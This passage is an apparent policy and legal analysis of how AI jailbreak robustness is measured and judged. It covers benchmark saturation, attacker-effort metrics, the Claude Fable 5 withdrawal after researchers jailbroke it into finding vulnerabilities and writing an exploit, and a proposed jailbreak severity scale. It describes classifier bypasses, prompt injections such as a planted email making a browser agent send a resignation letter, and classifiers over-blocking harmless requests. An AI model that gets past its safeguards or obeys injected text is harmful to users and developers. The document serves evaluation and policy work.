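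HarmBench is harder to judge. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran it and four other safety tests on 24 models, and the collection now covers 81. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of the collection's sets of harmful requests, but only 67% on HarmBench, counting an answer as a pass only if both automated judges gave it a perfect safety score. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page uses the same 81 models' results and marks the test as saturated. The low average and the saturated label can both be right, because the best few models may be indistinguishable even if the average over all 81 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

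A quarter of HarmBench's items ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that three separate traits, for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and copyright, predicted models' results better than a single tendency to refuse. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it stricter about song lyrics without making it more resistant to requests about weapons. HELM also sends the requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps them in 16 kinds of attack, so a good HELM score doesn't rule out a weakness like Kimi's.

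AdvBench has aged badly for a different reason. An older language model wrote its prompts in 2023, and many are nearly the same. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined it with parts of HarmBench and StrongREJECT, then removed near-duplicates and a few out-of-scope items. Only 360 of AdvBench's 520 prompts remained, compared with 285 of StrongREJECT's 313. StrongREJECT's prompts ask for specific information, which makes answers easier to grade. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's tests, StrongREJECT's own grader gave the 13 small models an average harmfulness score of 0.21 out of 1. That leaves some room to compare small models, but it doesn't show whether the test can still separate the best commercial ones.

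### What it costs to keep a test fresh

Gray Swan keeps the questions in its Frontier Hazard Tracker private so that they stay out of training data. In its November 2026 results for biological misuse, the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test still separates Google's model from OpenAI's two, but telling those two apart with confidence would take about 29,000 independent attempts on each.

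Keeping a test private makes it harder to train on the questions, but scores can still reach the ceiling as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found private tests no less saturated than public ones, though their sample included only four private tests. Outsiders also can't check a private test for faulty questions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a fault in AgentDojo, whose tasks are public. The planted text replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so an agent that correctly ignored the attack would still fail the task.

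Regular new editions need a supply of attacks, and prize contests are a fairly cheap source. In one three-week Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts and found 8,648 successful prompt injections. The prizes totalled $40,000, so the organiser spent less than $5 per successful attack before paying for staff, computing and checking. A larger programme offers $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). New editions, such as MLCommons' numbered versions, also add the cost of rerunning older models to keep scores comparable.

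Software can instead write new attacks for each system. When a filter called PIGuard protected DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded, but the attacks generated by *AutoDojo* worked 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. A test that counted only static attacks would not have revealed either problem.

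The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 is meant to catch the second problem by scoring harmful and harmless requests together. It is a weighted average of five evaluations, run on 56 models, and counts refusing harmful requests more than answering harmless ones. For now it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids many arguments about the right answer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the companies' own services, but runs open models without separate safety filters, as an attacker could. The scores therefore compare what an attacker would face, and don't show which company trained its model better.

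Combining the two rates into one score can hide differences that a regulator cares about. Suppose refusals count twice as much as harmless answers. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones scores 91.7. A model that refuses 90% and answers 95% gets the same score, although it complies with twice as many harmful requests. Separate pass marks avoid this but require maintaining two sets of questions. A test that scores both kinds of request can still become saturated. Stanford AIMS lists *XSTest*, which pairs harmless questions with harmful lookalikes, as saturated.

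### What developers can know in advance

Refreshing a test gives developers less advance notice of what they will be judged on, and fair notice is what makes a fixed rule attractive. Even when the questions are private, though, developers can still know the topics, the kinds of attack, the grader and the pass mark, much as a learner driver knows what the examiner will check but not the route. That is reasonable notice, as long as each edition of the test is about as hard as the last.

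If a new edition of the test is harder than the last, an unchanged model could pass in January and fail in June. Exam boards repeat some questions in each edition to measure changes in difficulty. A jailbreak test could do the same, although the repeated questions would be the most likely to leak. The regulator could also keep a pass valid for a fixed period, such as six months, and announce the next edition's methods before that period ends.

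Developers could regain some certainty by taking the private test confidentially before release. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts, because model B in the earlier example had better than even odds of passing at least once in three tries. The regulator could also publish questions it no longer used so that outsiders could check them for faults.

When a test generates new attacks for each model, developers have less notice of what they will be tested on, because nobody knows beforehand what the attacking program will find. The more closely such a test imitates real attackers, the more it resembles a reasonable-expectation standard, except that the developer gets the result before release.

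## Whether attacker effort can be measured reliably

A reasonable-expectation standard requires a developer to hold off the attackers it should expect. To apply it, a court needs to know how much effort it takes to break the model's safeguards, and two competent evaluators who measure this separately should get similar answers. If one finds that it takes an hour and the other finds that it takes a week, the developer can't tell before release whether it has done enough, and each side at a trial will hire the evaluator whose number it prefers.

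Evaluators use four main measures of attacker effort: the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the hours bounty hunters spend without finding one, the money or computing power an attack uses, and the share of requests for which an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Computing power is the easiest to reproduce, but it leaves out skill, which may be what most attackers lack. Expert hours include skill but depend heavily on who the expert is.

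### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute usually reports attacker effort as time, such as the six hours it needed to break GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in spring 2026. In February, the institute had announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institute's best-known times come from December 2025, when Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first model's safeguards in about ten minutes and the second's in more than seven hours. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that safeguards had weakened by spring.

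The ten-minute figure also excludes most of the work. The AI Security Institute explains that its tester used an already public attack on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second. Someone had spent time inventing the public attack, and an evaluator who didn't know of it might have needed hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one.

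A single time for a whole model would hide large differences between topics. In Davies's example, the same model took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other harmful topics. The time to break different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

A regulator also can't estimate the effort from how capable a model is. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies thinks companies' investment in safeguards explains most of the improvement. The comparison used attack success rates, though, so it doesn't directly show how capability relates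 to expert hours.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and luck makes it less reliable still. Suppose testers try ideas until one works, with the same chance of success in every hour. If a single search takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about two hours to 280. With one search on each of two equally robust models, the times would differ by a factor of at least 39 in one comparison out of 20, so the institute's 40-fold difference is only just large enough to rule out chance at the same confidence level.

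Real searches probably vary less than this, because testers build on what they have already learned. The second model also required a new attack, which is evidence of better safeguards however long the search took. But a court deciding whether a model met a ten-hour requirement would need more than one search. If ten separate teams averaged seven hours, the true average would probably lie between about four and 15 hours. Hiring ten expert teams for every release would be expensive, and there may not be enough of them.

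### Searches that find nothing

A bounty programme pays outsiders who find a way past the safeguards, and a developer may want credit for the hours participants spend without success. If participants spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one discovery per 1,000 hours. FAR.AI used the same arithmetic to put a minimum price on breaking the models it couldn't break in its test.

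The limit applies only to people like the participants. If specialists contributed 100 of the 3,000 hours, the limit for specialists is one jailbreak per 33 hours, so the result is consistent with a specialist finding one in less than a working week. The organiser also has to know how long people spent, and someone who finds a jailbreak may keep it or sell it elsewhere instead of reporting it.

Two evaluators can also publish opposite verdicts on the same safeguards because one searched longer. One might stop after ten hours and report that the safeguards held, while the other breaks them in the twelfth hour. Both should report how many hours they searched as well as the outcome, so that others can combine the results.

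For example, suppose five teams attack a model. Three succeed, after four, nine and 15 hours, and the other two give up after 20 hours each. The successful teams took 9.3 hours on average. All five teams spent 68 hours in total and found three jailbreaks, or one per 22.7 hours. The second figure is the better estimate if the chance of success per hour stays roughly constant, because the first leaves out the time spent by the teams that failed. A developer that published only the two failures would make the model seem harder to jailbreak than it is.

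### Success after many attempts

Automated attackers can simply count attempts. If each has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This formula makes small differences in a success rate easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That change would cut an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 98% to 19%.

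But attempts usually aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to break than others. Three models could each give harmful help in 1% of single attempts and still differ enormously under repeated attack:

| How the 1% arises | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
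| One request in 100 always works and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

This explains why the formula predicted 57% for one of Bayoumi and colleagues' defences when the true figure after ten attempts was 16%. Franco's tests of Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. The adaptive search ran for up to three steps, and just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. If the chance of success had been the same at every step, only about a third would have come then.

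The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn. If an attacker's chance per attempt starts at 1% and rises to 2% after 50 failures, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 78% instead of 63%. Monitoring can make the formula overestimate the danger. If the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with a constant 1% chance per attempt has only an 18% chance of succeeding, unless they can open another account.

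Evaluators therefore need to run the number of attempts they care about, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model counts as withstanding *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. These tests leave out the filters and monitoring that protect the finished product, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI expected its GPT-5.6 results to vary more at high budgets partly for this reason. FAR.AI's graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If such errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would have about a 90% chance of being wrongly recorded as broken at least once in 100 attempts. People can prevent this by checking every reported success, which takes much less work than checking every answer.

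### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Attempts also differ in how much computation they require. One attack may send a ready-made prompt, while another tests 128 candidates before choosing what to send. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. An earlier proposal, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also compared attacks under the same limit on computation, and limited how far their text could depart from ordinary language.

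A model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, so a 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target, the grader and any model that helps the attacker. They then find the average number of operations per request at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

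They tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each attack got up to ten attempts at each of 200 requests from HarmBench, and they repeated every run ten times. The table gives the results for six of the models, in trillions of operations. A dash means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests.

| Model | Gradient-based attack | Attacker model that revises prompts | Fixed templates |
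|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | – | 31 | 21 |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |
| Tulu 3 after its first stage of further training | – | – | 52 |
| Tulu 3 after its final stage | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Two evaluators who ran the same software would agree closely. Each 95% margin of error was at most 10% of the estimate. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on a second set of requests, from JailbreakBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. No one has shown comparable agreement when effort is measured in expert hours.

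Evaluators who chose different attacks could still disagree about which model was safer. The extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with two of the attacks but much easier with the gradient-based one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look very different from the text a gradient-based attack produces.

A sensible attacker would use whichever attack takes the least effort, so the lowest number in each row is the best guide to the effort required. By that measure, the extra safety training raised the effort needed to break Qwen3 by only about 16%. The effort also varied about fivefold between topics, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A developer could therefore report a good average for a model that is poorly protected against cybercrime requests.

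Counting operations also favours large models. Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 with the gradient-based attack takes 20 times as many operations, but the model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation needed to run it. It did resist somewhat better. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded on 73% of requests, compared with 99% on the smaller model. With fixed templates, the success rate fell only from 99% on the smaller model to 94% on the larger one.

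The published totals also don't match the paper's description. At the text lengths the paper gives, the grader alone would need roughly 30 trillion operations per attempt, more than the 8 trillion reported for breaking half of the requests on the smallest model. An evaluator who worked from the description would get different totals from one who ran the paper's software.

All these attacks take little computing time in practice. Even the slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. No serious criminal would give up because an attack took three minutes instead of ten seconds. The attacks were standard ones that the team hadn't adapted to particular defences, and the models had no commercial filters. The method can rank models, but a court couldn't tell from these results whether any of them would resist a determined attacker.

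The method would be harder to apply to closed models, because outsiders generally don't know how many parameters those models have. An evaluator can measure effort in dollars instead, but then the developer's prices affect the result. If a company halves its prices, an attack through its paid service costs half as much, although the safeguards haven't changed.

### Who decides that an attack worked

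Franco's study of Anthropic's models shows why effort matters for frontier systems too. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look almost equally vulnerable to the adaptive search, which succeeded on 8.5% and 8.8% of requests. But a single attempt without feedback succeeded on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 7.6% for Fable 5.1. An attacker making little effort would therefore succeed much more often against Fable 5.1, which the adaptive results alone don't show. The single-attempt attack succeeded on only 0.4% of requests for Fable 5, though the newer attacking model used against Fable 5.1 may explain some of that difference.

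*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also measures how much graders disagree. Five judge models assessed the same 6,840 answers that an earlier scorer had flagged as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. The table combines results from the adaptive search and the attack that needs fewer resources, and shows how the success rate per attempt changes with the number of judges that must agree.

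| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule, so evaluators could agree on that with some confidence. They would disagree about which model is worst, because Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 when one judge is enough and better when at least three must agree. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold depending on the rule.

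Franco's headline figure changed for this reason. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judges agreed, and reported that the adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of requests. One of those judges had confirmed almost everything the scorer flagged. The later version required four of five judges to agree, and the figure fell to 8.5%.

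The number of expert hours recorded also depends on this decision, because evaluators stop counting when they decide that the jailbreak works. The AI Security Institute counts a jailbreak as working only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An evaluator who accepted any compliant answer would stop sooner and report that the model was less resistant.

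### Changes during and after the test

Developers often repair safeguards while testers are still trying to break them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This makes the product safer, but the reported time may describe a version that no customer can use. Evaluators could solve much of this problem by timing each round separately and having the developer make no changes during the last one.

OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure measures the company's own effort but not how much effort an attacker would need.

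The time an attack takes also depends on the testers' access. The institute's testers could see GPT-5.6's classifier decisions as they happened, which probably saved them time, so an ordinary attacker with the same skill might have needed longer. An evaluator should therefore report time, skill and access separately, as the points system for smart cards does, before anyone combines them into a single score.

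Even a careful measurement goes out of date as attackers get better tools. Anyone able to build something like the institute's automated attack from February 2026 could pay for computing instead of days of expert work. The institute found in 2026 that AI agents score higher on capability tests when evaluators let them use more computing power. An evaluator who caps an automated attacker's computing budget may similarly underestimate what it could do with a larger one. Davies said that the institute's attacks had become more sophisticated whenever defences improved.

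A requirement of "at least ten expert hours" would therefore become easier or harder to meet as attackers' tools changed, even if the requirement and the model stayed the same. Evaluators could correct for this by having the same people attack an older reference model during the same period, using the same software. Suppose one team takes two hours to break the reference model and 20 hours to break the new one. A second team that works twice as fast might take one hour for the reference model and ten hours for the new one. Both teams would find that the new model takes ten times as long to break.

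Comparing a new model with a reference model works only if greater skill and better tools help equally against both. A newly published attack could break the reference model in minutes and leave the new one unaffected, making the new model look far stronger than it did the week before. Using several reference models would reduce the problem but take more expert time. A court would still have to decide how many times more effort it should take to break a reasonable developer's model than to break the reference.

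## Which jailbreaks should count as failures: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak that anyone can find in ten minutes may still be harmless if it only unlocks help that people can easily get elsewhere. Fixed tests avoid this question of harm by using requests that experts have already judged harmful. But when someone reports a new jailbreak in a released model, the developer and the government have to decide how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one such report, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

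### Release and withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied.

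Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

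Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. At about 5:30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter putting both versions under export controls.

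The Commerce Department's controls barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

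### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's first description of it, a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

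Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the order seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had written. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and the model had answered as it should. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them, so a model that refuses to look for them mostly hurts defenders.

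Officials were more worried about what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

Anthropic's tests only partly answer this concern, because they show that the help Amazon obtained was ordinary, but not that the same technique would have failed on harder code, where weaker models would have been no use. On the Friday morning, officials had a credible report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model exceptionally good at hacking, and little time to find out what else the technique could do, so they had reason to want a pause while someone checked. Two weeks later they had much less reason to worry, since the joint review had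 apparently found nothing worse.

Later reporting suggests the officials were also reacting to Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and nobody had objected.

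A regulator can reasonably care how a company responds to a warning, as a court would in a negligence case. But a slow response doesn't make a trivial jailbreak more serious. If officials punish a developer's attitude through an order that cites the danger of its model, other developers can't tell whether they need to fix their attitude or their models.

### Jailbreaks of harmless requests

Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. Anthropic can't separate safe requests from dangerous ones exactly, so it blocks borderline requests too. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore have obtained only an answer that was safe to give.

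Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak on this basis. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it into ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

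| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
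| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category if weaker models could find them too. The exploit code is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A simple demonstration may not be serious enough to count, but the published list doesn't define the threshold. Anthropic's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work is therefore more convincing for the vulnerabilities than for the exploit.

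A legal rule that treated every bypass as a failure would also discourage developers from being cautious. Suppose two models can both find simple flaws in a piece of code. One developer allows this, while the other blocks it as a precaution and a user gets around the block. Both models have given the same help, but the rule would count a failure only against the more cautious developer. That developer could avoid this by narrowing its safety margin, which would make its model less safe. A rule should therefore depend on what help the model gave, regardless of whether the user had to bypass a safeguard.

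No developer could block every jailbreak. Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that officials asked for this, but if they did, they settled for much less. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. This doesn't excuse weak safeguards, because the proof doesn't cover how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt or how much harm it would do.

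### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that they were extremely strong.

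The downside was that Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports a small example of the wider problem. Its author was using Fable 5 to search for recent jailbreak research when the classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8.

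That substitution also limits how much safety the fix can have added. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a user who repeats Amazon's technique may get much the same help from the weaker model. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the original jailbreak did little harm, but it also means the 99% figure represents a small reduction in risk.

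The figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in one report, so a high score on that behaviour is unsurprising. To find out whether the fix works more broadly, testers who hadn't seen the new training data would need to vary the technique and try it on different software. If the classifier still blocked nearly every attempt, that would be evidence that Anthropic had fixed the underlying weakness, whereas a drop to 60% would mean it had fixed only the reported example.

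*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in a much broader test by FAR.AI a few weeks later. But FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so its test could miss a narrow technique like Amazon's. A developer with a good result on one kind of evidence could therefore still do badly on the other.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Software companies have had a common way to describe how serious a flaw is for nearly two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks that Anthropic and the government could both have used in June, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only cybersecurity, and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

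| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Weaker models or ordinary scanners do as well | It greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
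| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted researcher | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at getting a language model to cooperate. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses a professional hacker but take weeks of clever prompting to set up.

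Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 at CJS-1, so counting a model's known jailbreaks or averaging their levels would be badly misleading.

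The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula understates the risk, but they can't lower it. The draft gives examples of reasons to raise it, such as when a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to fix, or combines with other known jailbreaks into something worse. The minimum stops a developer from explaining away a high total, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes.

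### One jailbreak at two dates

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software, disclosed in December 2021.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same finding adds nothing and the level drops to CJS-0. Anthropic's limit on lowering a score must therefore apply within a single assessment, because a later assessment can start from a lower total.

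The table adds an intermediate stage and uses invented scores, on the assumption that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Axis | No other tool finds the flaw | A few specialist tools find it | Every scanner finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Total of 10 | Total of 7 | CJS-0, scoring stops |

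Dropping from 4 to 1 on the first axis lowers the total by only three points, but dropping from 1 to 0 reduces the whole score to zero. Whether a jailbreak counts at all can therefore depend on a small disagreement about whether other tools are quite as good.

Anthropic's tests indicated that weaker models did equally well on the jailbreak in the Amazon report. If so, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. But Anthropic had also told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, and Moussouris thought it consisted of ordinary questions. Those descriptions imply high scores for ease and discoverability, so an official who saw even a slight capability gain could have reached a much higher total from the same facts.

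Still, the scale would have narrowed the argument to whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything that weaker models didn't, which both sides could test. That testing took days or weeks, while the government acted within about a day of Amazon's call. Officials would also need a rule for what to do while the score is uncertain. A short restriction on the affected capability, with a deadline for the tests, would do less damage than withdrawing the whole model.

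The date of the assessment also matters in court. Delay would make a developer look better on this scale, although hindsight usually counts against a defendant. By the time of a trial, other models would probably have similar capabilities, so a jailbreak that was dangerous when criminals used it could score zero. A court would have to compare the model with the tools available on the day of the attack.

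### Which other tools count

Whoever applies the scale also has to decide what attackers "already have". Scale AI's latest figures show how much help is available from less careful developers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

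If an open model will already do something dangerous, a jailbreak that gets a closed model to do it adds little danger, so it makes sense to deal with other jailbreaks first. But a legal rule that excused such jailbreaks would let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Judge Hand rejected a similar excuse from the tug owners.

It could also become circular. Suppose the same technique breaks two companies' equally capable models. Each company can say that its jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from the other company's model. Both score zero, although attackers have gained a great deal. A drafter could prevent this by comparing each model only with help available without a jailbreak. The comparison would still include open models that answer freely, but neither company could use the other's jailbroken model as an excuse.

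An older scale treats this case the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which a bounty programme uses to rank submissions, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 on how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on, and how dangerous the resulting answers are. A technique therefore scores higher if it breaks every company's models. This scale is useful for judging how dangerous a technique is to the public, while Anthropic's is better for judging how much one company's model has added to the danger.

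### Who gives the score

Two of Anthropic's axes depend on attacker effort, which is hard to measure. The discoverability score also depends on whether the researcher publishes the technique. If a trusted researcher keeps a hard-to-find technique secret, the score is zero, and if the researcher publishes it, the score rises to the maximum. A developer could then blame the researcher for making the jailbreak severe, even if the developer had ignored a private warning for months.

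That worry has some basis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale gives researchers a way to argue back, as long as the developer isn't the only one who can apply it.

Resilient Cyber also argues that companies that write and maintain the scale for their own products will have trouble persuading others to trust it. The newsletter would prefer that the scale be maintained by a body such as OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System covers many kinds of AI flaw and is at version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies are founding members too.

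In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style scale of its own. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest change is that an industry body now backs the proposal, which makes it easier for competing developers to adopt. The Forum's backing doesn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection, because the Forum represents the companies whose models would be scored.

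The history of CVSS also suggests caution about attaching legal consequences to a severity score. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Under its current method, the agency also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them.

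Anthropic's scale also leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This omission matters even more for prompt injection. When a planted email made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter, the harm came entirely from what the agent had permission to do. The email gave the attacker no new hacking ability, so its capability gain would be zero.

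### The government's unpublished threshold

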